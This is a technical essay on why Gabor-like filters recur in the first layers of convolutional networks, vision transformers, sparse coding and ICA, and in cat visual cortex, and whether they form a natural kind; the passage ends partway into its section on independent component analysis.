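# Gabor-like filters in the first layer of vision networks: why they recur and whether they form a natural kind

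## What are Gabor filters, and where do they turn up?

A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes, strong in the middle and fading towards the rim. When a computer slides it across an image, the filter picks out edges and bars of one width and one tilt. Engineers have built such filters by hand for decades. Similar filters also appear without being designed, in the first layer of neural networks that learn to recognise photographs, in statistical models of pictures of woods and rocks, and in the responses of cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. People who study neural networks often treat this as the best-documented case of separate systems learning the same thing. An obvious deflating explanation is that all of these systems take in the same kind of picture.

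### Filters and first layers

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A filter is a smaller grid of numbers, called weights. Applying the filter to a patch of the image means multiplying each weight by the value of the pixel underneath it and adding up the products. The total is the filter's response to that patch.

The 3 × 3 filter that textbooks call the Prewitt operator has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. In this example, dark pixels are 0 and bright pixels are 1.

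| Patch under the filter | Its three rows of pixels | Sum, row by row | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark on the left | 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| The same edge turned by 90 degrees | 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Uniform bright patch | 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge | 0 0 1 / 0 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 1 0 0 / 1 0 0 / 1 0 0 | −1 − 1 − 1 | −3 |

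The filter's response to the turned edge is zero because each row of that patch has uniform brightness, so the −1 and the +1 cancel. They also cancel on the uniform patch, whatever its brightness, because the weights sum to zero. The diagonal edge still produces two thirds of the full response because a filter three pixels tall can only measure angle coarsely.

Sliding the filter over the whole image and writing down the response at each position produces a new image, bright wherever the old one has an edge of the right kind. This is convolution. (Strictly, convolution rotates the filter by 180 degrees first. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, points out that most image-processing software skips the rotation and keeps the name. With learned filters it makes no difference, because training would simply arrive at the rotated weights.)

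A convolutional network stacks layers of this operation. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe the basic arrangement as a row of units that all apply the same small linear filter, each to its own part of the input. A real layer has dozens of such filters or more. Their weights start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce the whole network's errors.

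The first layer is the set of learned filters that act directly on the pixels. Each filter computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. A fixed nonlinearity follows, typically one that replaces negative sums with zero (the reversed edge in the table would go from −3 to 0). Each first-layer weight corresponds to one pixel, so anyone can print a filter's weights as a small picture. Weights in deeper layers multiply the outputs of other filters, and printing them reveals much less.

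### The Gabor function

The Prewitt operator is about the crudest oriented filter there is. The Gabor function describes larger and smoother ones. It is a sinusoidal grating (evenly spaced light and dark stripes) multiplied by a Gaussian envelope (a bell-shaped bump). In the form that Mély and Serre (2016), in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, use for cells in the cortex, the weight at a point x pixels across and y pixels up from the filter's centre is

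w(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

with u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The coordinates u and v are just x and y after a rotation: u runs across the stripes and v runs along them. Five parameters fix the shape.

- θ, the orientation, turns the whole pattern. At θ = 0 the stripes stand upright, and the filter responds to vertical edges and bars.
- λ, the wavelength, is the distance from one light stripe to the next. Its inverse is the spatial frequency, in cycles per pixel, so a short wavelength picks up fine detail.
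- φ, the phase, slides the stripes along under the envelope. At φ = 0 a light stripe sits in the centre with a dark one on either side, which matches a bright bar. At 90 degrees a light and a dark stripe lie side by side, which matches an edge.
- σ, the envelope width, sets how far the pattern extends across the stripes. Together with λ it settles how many stripes are visible before they fade.
- γ, the aspect ratio, stretches or squashes the envelope along the stripes. Values below 1 give long stripes, and long stripes make the filter more selective for angle.

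For example, with λ = 8 pixels, σ = 4, γ = 0.5 and φ = 0, the weight at the centre is 1. It is −0.61 four pixels to either side, in the middle of a dark stripe, and only 0.14 eight pixels out, in the next light stripe. So the filter looks like one bright bar between two dark ones, with faint stripes outside. Its weights sum to nearly zero (under one per cent of the envelope's sum), so it barely responds to a uniform patch.

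Birchfield ran four Gabor filters, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, over bars at the same four angles. The filter at 0 degrees gave 2,580 for the bar at its own angle, 612 for each of the two bars 45 degrees away, and 343 for the bar at right angles.

Learned filters seldom match the Gabor formula exactly. Even for cells in the cortex, Mély and Serre note that derivatives of a Gaussian also fit very well. "Gabor-like" is therefore the safer term for any filter that is localised (it occupies a small area), oriented (it responds most strongly to one angle) and band-pass (it responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies), whether or not a Gabor function fits it closely.

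### From telecommunications to AlexNet

Gabor functions were first proposed for signals in time. A signal's spread in time multiplied by its spread in frequency cannot fall below a fixed minimum, so precision in one limits precision in the other. A click, for example, happens at an exact moment but contains every frequency, while a pure tone has an exact frequency but no beginning or end. In 1946 the physicist Dennis Gabor proposed building signals out of sine waves under a Gaussian envelope, which reach this minimum. According to *From Fourier expansions to Gabor expansions*, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which has the same mathematics, strongly influenced him. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge add that he had broadcasting in mind, and that the pieces are not orthogonal to one another, which makes it hard to calculate how much of each a given signal needs. The same trade-off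 applies to images, with position in place of time. The filter with σ = 4 above has a frequency response centred on 0.125 cycles per pixel with a spread of about 0.04. Doubling σ would halve that spread but double the width of the area the filter covers, so a strong response would locate an edge less precisely.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the shape in 1958 with no formula in mind. They were recording from single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats, and the cells did not respond to the round spots of light that drive cells in the retina. After hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument and, as Hubel recalled in a passage that *The life of the cortical column* quotes, "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to a faint line of shadow from the edge of the slide, which lay at an angle that made the cell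 fire.

They went on to map receptive fields. *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence its firing. Modellers also use the term for the pattern of weights within that region, which experimenters can estimate by showing an animal random noise and recording the cell's response. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes a cell with an upright excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. A vertical slit of light drove it strongly, but a horizontal slit had no effect, nor did a spot large enough to cover the entire field. These results match the first three rows of the table above, with a bar in place of an edge, and the 1959 paper explains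 them with the same arithmetic. The vertical slit covers only the excitatory strip, while the horizontal one covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks.

By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". That count is a little uncertain, because they had studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli and were less sure how those cells' regions were arranged. In a simple cell, the effects of light add up within each excitatory or inhibitory region and cancel between opposing regions, so a map of the regions roughly predicts the response to any shape. In simple cells with a narrow central strip, turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from the preferred orientation usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it.

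In 1980 Stjepan Marcelja became the first to connect the formula with the physiology, observing that the measured profiles of simple cells, and their tuning to spatial frequency, closely follow Gabor's elementary signals. In 1985 John Daugman extended the function and its uncertainty bound to two dimensions, which adds orientation, and argued that simple cells come close to the optimum. Birchfield counts this match with biology among the reasons Gabor filters became a standard tool in computer vision. Optimality is an incomplete explanation of the profiles' shape, because it accounts for the shape only if something makes the trade-off matter to the animal, and Gabor's mathematics doesn't establish that.

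Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, argued that the efficiency of an image code can be judged only against the images it is likely to encode, and compared Gabor-like codes on images of natural scenes with trees, rocks and bushes. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and Field used an algorithm to find a code instead of proposing one themselves. Their method, sparse coding, learns a set of patterns from which each image can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski used independent component analysis (ICA), which learns filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Both methods produced Gabor-like filters from patches of natural scenes, without using any brain data.

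The 2012 network AlexNet made deep learning the standard approach to recognising images. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes, and it beat earlier systems by a wide margin. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels by 11 in three colours. Each filter therefore has 363 free weights, compared with five parameters for the Gabor function above. Nothing in the training procedure specified stripes, but *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) describes the learned filters as mostly Gabor-like. Many of the others are blobs of colour.

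### What "the statistics of images" means

In a photograph of a dark roof against a bright sky, almost all pairs of neighbouring pixels are about equally bright, because both are sky or both are roof. Correlations like this between pairs of pixels, along with the variance of each pixel, are the second-order statistics of images. If these statistics are the same at every position in the frame, they contain exactly the same information as the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each spatial frequency.

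Whitening is a linear transformation that removes these correlations and gives every direction equal variance. In one photograph that Birchfield plots, the red and green values of the pixels have a correlation of 0.954, because shading brightens or darkens all the colours together, and the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. One way to whiten them is to describe each pixel by the sum and the difference of its red and green values, then divide each of those by its own standard deviation, which makes the cloud round. (If red and green vary equally, the variance of the sum is about 42 times that of the difference.) Whitening all the pixels of the roof photograph together weakens its broad areas of light and dark and strengthens the fine detail, so that sky and roof fade to similar greys and the roofline stands out. A round cloud stays round however it is rotated, so infinitely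 many sets of filters whiten the same images, and second-order statistics alone give no reason to prefer one set over another.

If we break the roof photograph into its component waves and shift each one sideways by a random amount without changing its strength, the power spectrum and pairwise correlations stay the same, but the picture turns into something like fog. The roofline existed only because many waves lined up along it, and pairwise correlations don't capture that alignment. Regularities of this sort are called higher-order statistics.

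Excess kurtosis is one number that distinguishes the two pictures. An edge filter's responses to the fog follow a bell curve, or nearly. Over the original photograph, most responses are close to zero and a few, along the roofline, are very large. For responses that average zero, excess kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, minus 3. Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian a value of zero. If 90 out of 100 positions give a response of 0, five give +3 and five give −3, the mean square is 0.9 and the mean fourth power is 8.1, so the excess kurtosis is 8.1/0.81 − 3 = 7. Responses split equally between +1 and −1 have an excess kurtosis of −2.

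### A natural kind, or just what pictures are like?

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call it "a widely accepted fact" that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. They use it to introduce the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They present the hypothesis as speculative, and their own evidence beyond the first layer as anecdotal. They suggest that if it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". Gabor-like filters would be the first entry. The comparison is ambitious because chemical elements are the stock example of a natural kind, a grouping that reflects real structure in the world, so that what a chemist learns from one sample of gold holds for the next.

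The filters may also recur simply because of the scenes these systems take in. A cat, a sparse-coding algorithm and AlexNet have very little in common as mechanisms, but each takes in scenes full of edges. If the filters reflect those scenes, we can learn much more from their recurrence about the scenes than about the systems that learn from them. But a cause that keeps producing the same bundle of properties in such different mechanisms might be what makes a grouping a natural kind. The recurrence could therefore be evidence of a natural kind, a by-product of what images are like, or both.

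## How close to universal are they in trained networks?

People often say that nearly every convolutional network trained on photographs learns Gabor filters in its first layer. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues went further in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), writing that all such networks tend to learn either Gabor filters or blobs of colour, and that any other result makes researchers suspect badly chosen training settings or a software bug. The networks they cited had quite different objectives: classifying photographs, modelling the probability of unlabelled images, and representing images sparsely.

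If researchers who find noise in a first layer change the learning rate and train again, the noisy filters never appear in a paper, and the published record probably overstates the regularity. It's hard to know how often this happens. The usual claim of universality also conflates two ideas, that networks learn the same family of filters and that they learn the same individual filters. The evidence for the first is much better.

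### AlexNet's 96 filters

Most people picture AlexNet's first layer when they think of these filters. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that some of its 96 filters are selective for frequency and orientation, and others are coloured blobs. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so they split it across two, with half of the filters on each. The 48 filters on the first card are largely insensitive to colour, and most are oriented grey stripes, while the 48 on the second are largely specific to colour.

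About half of the best-known set of "Gabor filters" responds mainly to colour. Some of the coloured filters also have an orientation, such as an edge with green on one side and pink on the other, and still count as Gabor-like. A round blob has no orientation, so it doesn't count under any definition of the term.

The division of labour between the two graphics cards appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, though the cards sometimes swapped roles. Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed it to the network's restricted connections, because second-layer filters received input only from first-layer filters on their own card, and the two halves first met in the third layer. The even split into 48 filters of each sort came from dividing the network to fit the cards' limited memory, not from anything about photographs. A pattern's recurrence in every run is therefore not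 enough to show that it comes from the images.

### Same family, different filters

Yosinski and colleagues tested whether one network can use another's filters. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (the labelled photographs used to train AlexNet) into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. Then they copied the first layer of network A, froze it, added seven new layers and trained those on B's classes. The hybrid did about as well as a network trained entirely on B, which classified 62.5 per cent of its test images correctly. Copying the first two layers also worked almost perfectly, but copying three or more lowered accuracy.

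As a control, they ran the same procedure with B's own layers. Freezing B's first layer and retraining the rest did not lower accuracy. Freezing the first four or five layers did, even though the filters were B's own, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another and retraining the later layers from scratch did not restore that fit. Random, untrained filters in the first layer also lowered accuracy, so performance depends on which filters that layer has. In a harder test, one network learned man-made objects and the other natural ones. Copying seven layers then lowered accuracy by 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the random split.

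This is good evidence that first-layer filters are general, meaning that filters learned for one set of classes work well for another. But a network can do well with filters from another network even if it would be unlikely to learn the same ones itself.

To compare filters across networks directly, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of AlexNet's design, without its split across two graphics cards, on the same photographs. Only the random starting weights differed, and the four ended up almost equally accurate (between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent). They then ran ImageNet's validation photographs through two of the networks and correlated the responses of every unit in one with those of every unit in the same layer of the other. They paired the units in two ways. The looser method matched each unit with the one it correlated with most strongly,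 even if that one was already matched with another. The stricter method used each unit only once and maximised the total correlation.

The first layer matched better than most of the layers above it. Its best pairs had correlations close to 1, but its worst were near 0.3. About 16 of the 96 first-layer units, or 17 per cent, had correlations below 0.5 with every unit in the other network. That share was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth.

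One filter in six had no close counterpart, even though the networks had the same design, photographs and task, which made this about the easiest test possible. However, a filter without a close counterpart may still be the same kind of filter. For example, two Gabor filters can differ only in phase, by 90 degrees, so that one matches a bar and the other an edge. Before the nonlinearity, their responses at the same position are uncorrelated over any images whose statistics are the same everywhere. If one network has the bar version and the other has the edge version, a comparison based on correlation will not match them.

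A second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that much of the mismatch is of this sort. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a first-layer unit with an error of 0.235. The error was 0.170 without the penalty and 0.517 with the heaviest one. So small groups of filters in the two networks span roughly the same space, even though the individual filters differ. Neither experiment tests whether the filters are Gabor-like, since two identical orange blobs would also match perfectly.

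### Networks after AlexNet

In InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, most first-layer units also fall into two families, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, but they are messy versions. This is probably because the error signals that drive learning start at the output and did not reach the first layer very well. InceptionV1 came before batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, two techniques that make deep networks much easier to train.

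Its Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, as they do in other vision networks. This happens because the nonlinearity removes a filter's negative responses, so detecting the reversed edge requires a second filter with the signs flipped. The next layer can then combine the two and respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Because of these pairs, anyone counting a network's Gabor filters counts many of them twice.

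AlexNet and InceptionV1 are old networks, and the newer evidence tends to come from one network at a time. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) repeats that first layers learn Gabor-like filters "in a wide range of settings", but cites the 2012 AlexNet paper for this. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) covers AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, all trained on ImageNet, but displays only AlexNet's filters.

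Published descriptions of early filters differ for the ResNet family, which replaced AlexNet in most research. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) shows filters from the early layers of a ResNet-50, most of which are plainly oriented. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet in the ordinary way. It reached a respectable 73.9 per cent accuracy, but they describe its first layer as noisy high-frequency patterns. Smooth Gabor-like filters appeared when they trained the same design to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness.

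The ordinary ResNet-34 is a problem for the "nearly every" claim because it had a standard design, was trained on standard photographs, and worked. The difference may come from the training recipe or from how the filters were presented. Both pictures show only a selection of filters, so neither gives the proportion that are Gabor-like. Kihara and colleagues also stretched each filter to full contrast before printing it, which makes the noise in a nearly dead filter as visible as the stripes in a strong one.

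### Small kernels and small images

AlexNet's first-layer kernels are 11 pixels wide, but those of VGG16, another widely used classifier, are only 3 pixels wide. The shortest wavelength a pixel grid can represent is 2 pixels, so a 3 × 3 kernel fits at most one and a half cycles, with hardly any room for the stripes to fade towards the edges.

A 3 × 3 filter can match a Gabor function exactly and still leave its spatial frequency undetermined. The Prewitt operator, with its columns of −1, 0 and +1, is an example. A Gabor function with upright stripes, a phase of −90 degrees and no fading along the stripes (γ = 0) is zero in the middle column and has equal and opposite values in the outer two. With the right overall scale, it reproduces the Prewitt operator exactly at any wavelength above 2 pixels.

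Researchers get around this by enlarging the kernels. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* uses a VGG-11 with 7 × 7 kernels to make them easier to interpret, and finds rather smooth filters. *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) enlarges the first-layer kernels of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, then replaces the learned filters with fitted Gabor functions without losing accuracy. This is decent evidence about what such networks learn when their kernels are large enough, but the standard versions use 3 × 3 kernels. They may build something similar over several layers, since three stacked 3 × 3 layers cover 7 × 7 pixels, though it wouldn't be visible in the first layer alone.

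Tiny images may cause a similar problem. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained small networks on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a popular dataset whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The networks learned patches of opposed colours with no oriented stripes. It is difficult to say whether this was because the images were small, because there were few of them, or because the networks were small.

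Gabor filters can still be useful for tiny images, even if training doesn't reliably produce them. In *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pearce, Foong and Brintrup (2020) initialised small networks with 5 × 5 kernels using randomly parameterised Gabor functions instead of random noise. Together with a similar change to the final layer, this made learning slightly faster and final accuracy slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. In a test on handwritten digits, most of the benefit came from the Gabor filters.

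### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have been the main rivals of convolutional networks since about 2020. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches that don't overlap, then uses a bank of linear filters, each as large as a patch, to convert each patch into a list of numbers. This step is called the patch embedding, and *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) describes one with 768 filters. The filters act directly on the pixels, so they count as a first layer in the sense used here. Patches are commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, which is wide enough for a filter to contain a grating.

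Nordström et al. (2025) observe in *Quick ViTs* that the patch-embedding filters of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT III, look qualitatively different. DINOv2 learns from photographs without labels, and DeiT III learns from labelled ones. Nordström et al. found a similar difference when they applied the two training methods to their own design, which has built-in symmetry under mirror reflection and quarter turns. The training method therefore seems to visibly affect the first layer in transformers, although Yosinski and colleagues said it did not in convolutional networks.

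This is a judgement by eye, though, and for their own design Nordström et al. plotted the first 16 principal components of the filter bank, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. A principal component can spread over the entire patch even when every filter is small and local, so such a plot can suggest that two banks differ but can't show whether either consists of Gabor-like filters.

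Cutting the image into patches probably doesn't change the filters by itself. ConvMixer, the network in *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022), also begins with a patch embedding but uses convolutions from there on. Its embedding contains Gabor-like filters, "colorful globs" and some filters that look like noise, and it looks much the same with patches of 7 pixels as with patches of 14. The paper describes these filters as more structured than those of MLP-Mixer, which also starts from patches but has no convolutions after them. If that impression is right, the form of the first layer matters less than what the later layers do with its output. But the paper cautions against reading too much into the pictures, and one comparison of two designs is weak evidence.

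### How to decide whether a filter is Gabor-like

Most of the descriptions above come from people looking at pictures of the filters. That works well enough for AlexNet's cleaner stripes, but it gives no threshold for calling a filter Gabor-like, and two people could easily disagree about the noisy ones. There are several ways to measure how closely a filter resembles a Gabor function, and they can rank the same filters quite differently.

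The most direct way to test whether a filter is Gabor-like is to find the Gabor function closest to it and measure the difference. Hadji and Wildes did this for every filter in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, adjusting the function's frequency, orientation and width and taking the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of weights. In AlexNet's first layer the median error was just under 0.04, about the same as the error they got by adding 6 per cent random noise to a perfect Gabor filter. First-layer errors were larger in ResNet50 and largest in VGG16, and in all three networks errors dropped after the first layer. Hadji and Wildes suggest that kernel size may explain the order, since AlexNet has the largest first-layer kernels and VGG16 the smallest.

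The size of the weights could also explain the whole pattern, including the apparent improvement in deeper layers, since Hadji and Wildes don't describe rescaling the filters before fitting them. A filter with fewer inputs needs larger weights to produce a response of the same size, and larger weights mean larger fitting errors even when the shape fits equally well. Each first-layer filter has 363 weights in AlexNet, 147 in ResNet50 and 27 in VGG16. Filters in deeper layers usually have hundreds or thousands of inputs and correspondingly small weights.

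Correlation avoids this problem because it ignores the overall size of the weights. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) uses it to compare each filter with its fitted Gabor function, and keeps the 48 filters with the highest correlation for further analysis. This selection is reasonable for studying Gabor-like filters, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. The paper also reports that when the network had an extra filtering stage in front, the next layer (strictly, the second) contained only filters sharply tuned to orientation. When the researchers removed that stage, round, Gaussian-like filters appeared among the oriented ones. So the share of oriented filters in a layer depends partly on whether another layer does the unoriented filtering.

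A third measure is the strength of a filter's strongest spatial frequency divided by the average strength across all its frequencies. Striped filters score high because most of their strength is in one frequency, but some filters without stripes also score high. The table shows the first and third measures for three very simple 3 × 3 filters.

| Filter | Oriented? | Error of the best Gabor fit | Strongest frequency ÷ average |
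|---|---|---|---|
| Prewitt operator | Yes | 0 | 4.5 |
| Uniform patch | No | 0 | 9 |
| One bright pixel in the centre, zeros elsewhere | No | 0 | 1 |

A Gabor function can fit all three as closely as one likes. With a very wide envelope and a very long wavelength it is a uniform patch, and with a very narrow envelope it is a dot. A good fit therefore means little without limits on the parameters. Flat filters were among the worst fits for Hadji and Wildes, so their search evidently did not include such extreme parameters. The frequency score separates the three, but it ranks the uniform patch highest unless one leaves out the zero frequency. In practice, the score also differs little between trained and untrained filters. Leutenegger's filters averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 before any, with a spread of about 0.5 in each case.

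Another approach is to force the filters to be Gabor functions and see whether accuracy drops. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, did this to as many as the first three layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and two other designs, and the networks kept close to their usual accuracy on datasets of small images. Gabor functions are evidently good enough for these layers. But each layer also learns how to mix the outputs of its Gabor filters, which can compensate for a poor set, and the result doesn't show that networks learn Gabor functions when their filters are unconstrained.

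Researchers can also compare whole banks of filters instead of judging each filter individually. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) does this by comparing the banks' energy profiles. For individual filters, the loose definition from the previous section (localised, oriented and band-pass) is probably the best available, provided that researchers check all three properties and report how many filters fail.

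Convolutional networks trained successfully on large sets of natural colour photographs, with first-layer kernels about 7 pixels wide or wider, usually have many localised, oriented, band-pass filters in their first layer. These filters cover a range of angles and frequencies, and often come in pairs of opposite sign. The first layer usually also contains many colour-contrast filters that are not Gabor-like. Both families reappear when training starts from different random weights, but a substantial minority of the individual filters do not. There is no standard ratio between the two families. At least one ordinary ResNet-34 appears to be an exception to the overall pattern. The claim that Gabor-like filters recur has almost no content for 3 × 3 kernels, and it remains unsettled for vision transformers.

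## Why do sparse coding and independent component analysis produce them?

A trained classifier has so many layers that it is hard to tell which part of its training produces the striped filters in the first one. Sparse coding and ICA each have a single layer of filters, no labels, and a one-line objective, so researchers can change a term in the objective or change the data and see whether Gabor-like filters still appear. They do under most changes to the objective, but not when the images' higher-order statistics are removed.

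### Sparse coding

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated each patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns, or basis functions:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns φᵢ are the same for every patch. The coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch and give the amount of each pattern in it. The algorithm has to find both, and it does so by minimising

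E = Σₓᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the patch and its rebuilt version. Without this term, setting every coefficient to zero would minimize the objective. The sum over S is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes every active coefficient. The constant σ sets the scale of the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

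Olshausen and Field tried log(1 + x²), |x| and −e^(−x²) for S, and got similar results from all three. These functions all penalize one large coefficient less than several medium ones whose squares have the same sum. For example, the coefficients (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) both have squares that sum to 4. With log(1 + x²), the penalty is 1.61 for the first pair and 2.20 for the second. With x², the penalty would be 4 for both, so it would not favor a sparse code.

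Learning alternates between the coefficients and the patterns. With the patterns fixed, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. Patterns that overlap compete at this point, because using mostly the better one costs less than splitting the work. Then the algorithm adjusts the patterns:

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩

Here Î is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate, and the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. Each pattern moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to how active the pattern was. The algorithm also rescales the patterns so that all the coefficients have equal variance. Otherwise it could lower the penalty by making the patterns bigger and the coefficients smaller.

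Olshausen and Field used ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They filtered the images to whiten them approximately and remove the finest detail, then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The patterns started as random noise and settled after about 400,000 patches. The vast majority became localised, oriented and band-pass, though the low-frequency ones spread over more of the patch. Together, the patterns covered the full range of positions, orientations and scales. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for the random patterns, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the images' variance.

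Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on three sets of artificial images, one composed of scattered single pixels, one of gratings that filled the patch, and one of Gabor patches. The algorithm recovered the components of each set. So the stripes in the main experiment came from the photographs, at least in the sense that the same algorithm finds other features in images made of other components.

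### Why principal components are gratings

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and simpler way to find patterns in data. It uses only the covariances between pixels to find perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance as possible.

If the statistics are the same at every position, the covariance of two pixels depends only on their separation. Multiplying a pattern by the covariance matrix then blurs it in the same way everywhere. The principal components are the patterns that this blur changes only in strength. Apart from complications at the image patch's border, these are sine waves, because blurring a sine wave only makes it fainter. A Gabor patch contains a band of frequencies, and the blur weakens the higher ones more, so its shape changes. Since a sine wave isn't confined to one location, PCA gives gratings that span the whole image patch.

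The first few principal components of photographs look oriented, but Olshausen and Field ruled out edges as the cause. They showed that noise with the same power spectrum, like the scrambled roof photograph, has components that look identical.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed that pairs of pixels don't contain enough information about lines. They took a picture of squiggly lines and synthesised a new one that matched the joint distribution of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, but the new picture had no lines. The lines came back when they matched the joint distribution of 3 × 3 blocks instead. Any two dark pixels lie on some straight line, so it takes at least three to distinguish a line from a chance arrangement.

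### What whitening leaves open

Whitening doesn't solve this problem for PCA because any rotation of a set of whitening filters whitens equally well, as with the round cloud of red and green values. (If C is the covariance matrix of the pixels and W has one whitening filter in each row, WCWᵀ is the identity matrix, and so is QWCWᵀQᵀ for any rotation Q.) For patches of 12 × 12 pixels, choosing a rotation means fixing 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 numbers, and second-order statistics don't determine any of them. One extreme solution is the principal components scaled to equal variance. The other is a set of filters that each stay as close as possible to a single pixel and look like a bright dot with a dark surround. Gabor-like filters lie between these extremes, as do a great many filters that look like noise.

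Heavy tails can settle the matter, as an example with two sources shows. Suppose that every image mixes two independent ingredients, s₁ and s₂, each with unit variance and a Laplacian distribution. (The Laplacian has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 3.) After whitening, a filter at angle θ has the output

y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

Its variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle, so variance cannot reveal where the sources lie. The fourth power can. For these sources the mean of s² is 1 and the mean of s⁴ is 6, so the mean of y⁴ is 6 cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + 6 sin⁴θ. Subtracting 3, which is the same as 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)², leaves

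excess kurtosis = 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

| Angle of the filter | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (along s₁) | 1 | 3 |
| 15° | 1 | 2.63 |
| 30° | 1 | 1.88 |
| 45° (even mixture) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90° (along s₂) | 1 | 3 |

Turning the filter until its output has the heaviest tails therefore recovers one of the sources, because mixing independent sources makes the output more Gaussian. If the sources were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be zero at every angle and could not identify them. If each source took only the values +1 and −1, the excess kurtosis would be −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is highest at 45 degrees, so looking for heavy tails would lead to an equal mixture of the two sources.

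The method therefore needs images whose ingredients have heavy tails, and there is good evidence that filter responses to images have them. *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* compares a natural scene with a phase-scrambled version, which is the same sort of fog. A small round filter's responses are more sharply peaked around zero for the real scene. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2026) covers thousands of photographs and satellite images, as well as synthetic brain scans, and includes the responses of Gabor wavelets and AlexNet's first-layer filters. In every dataset, a mixture of Gaussians with different variances fitted substantially better than a single Gaussian or a Laplacian.

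Photographs can produce heavy tails by mixing variances, since a patch of sky has very little contrast and a patch of foliage has a lot. But a change of contrast affects every filter at that spot, whatever its orientation, and the round filter in the phase-scrambling example had heavy tails too. Heavy tails therefore single out oriented filters only if their tails are heavier than those of the alternatives.

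### Independent component analysis

*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) made that comparison. It models a patch x as the same sum of patterns as in sparse coding, x = As, where the columns of A are the patterns and s contains their amounts. ICA assumes that these amounts are statistically independent and fits a matrix of filters W so that the filter outputs, u = Wx, recover them.

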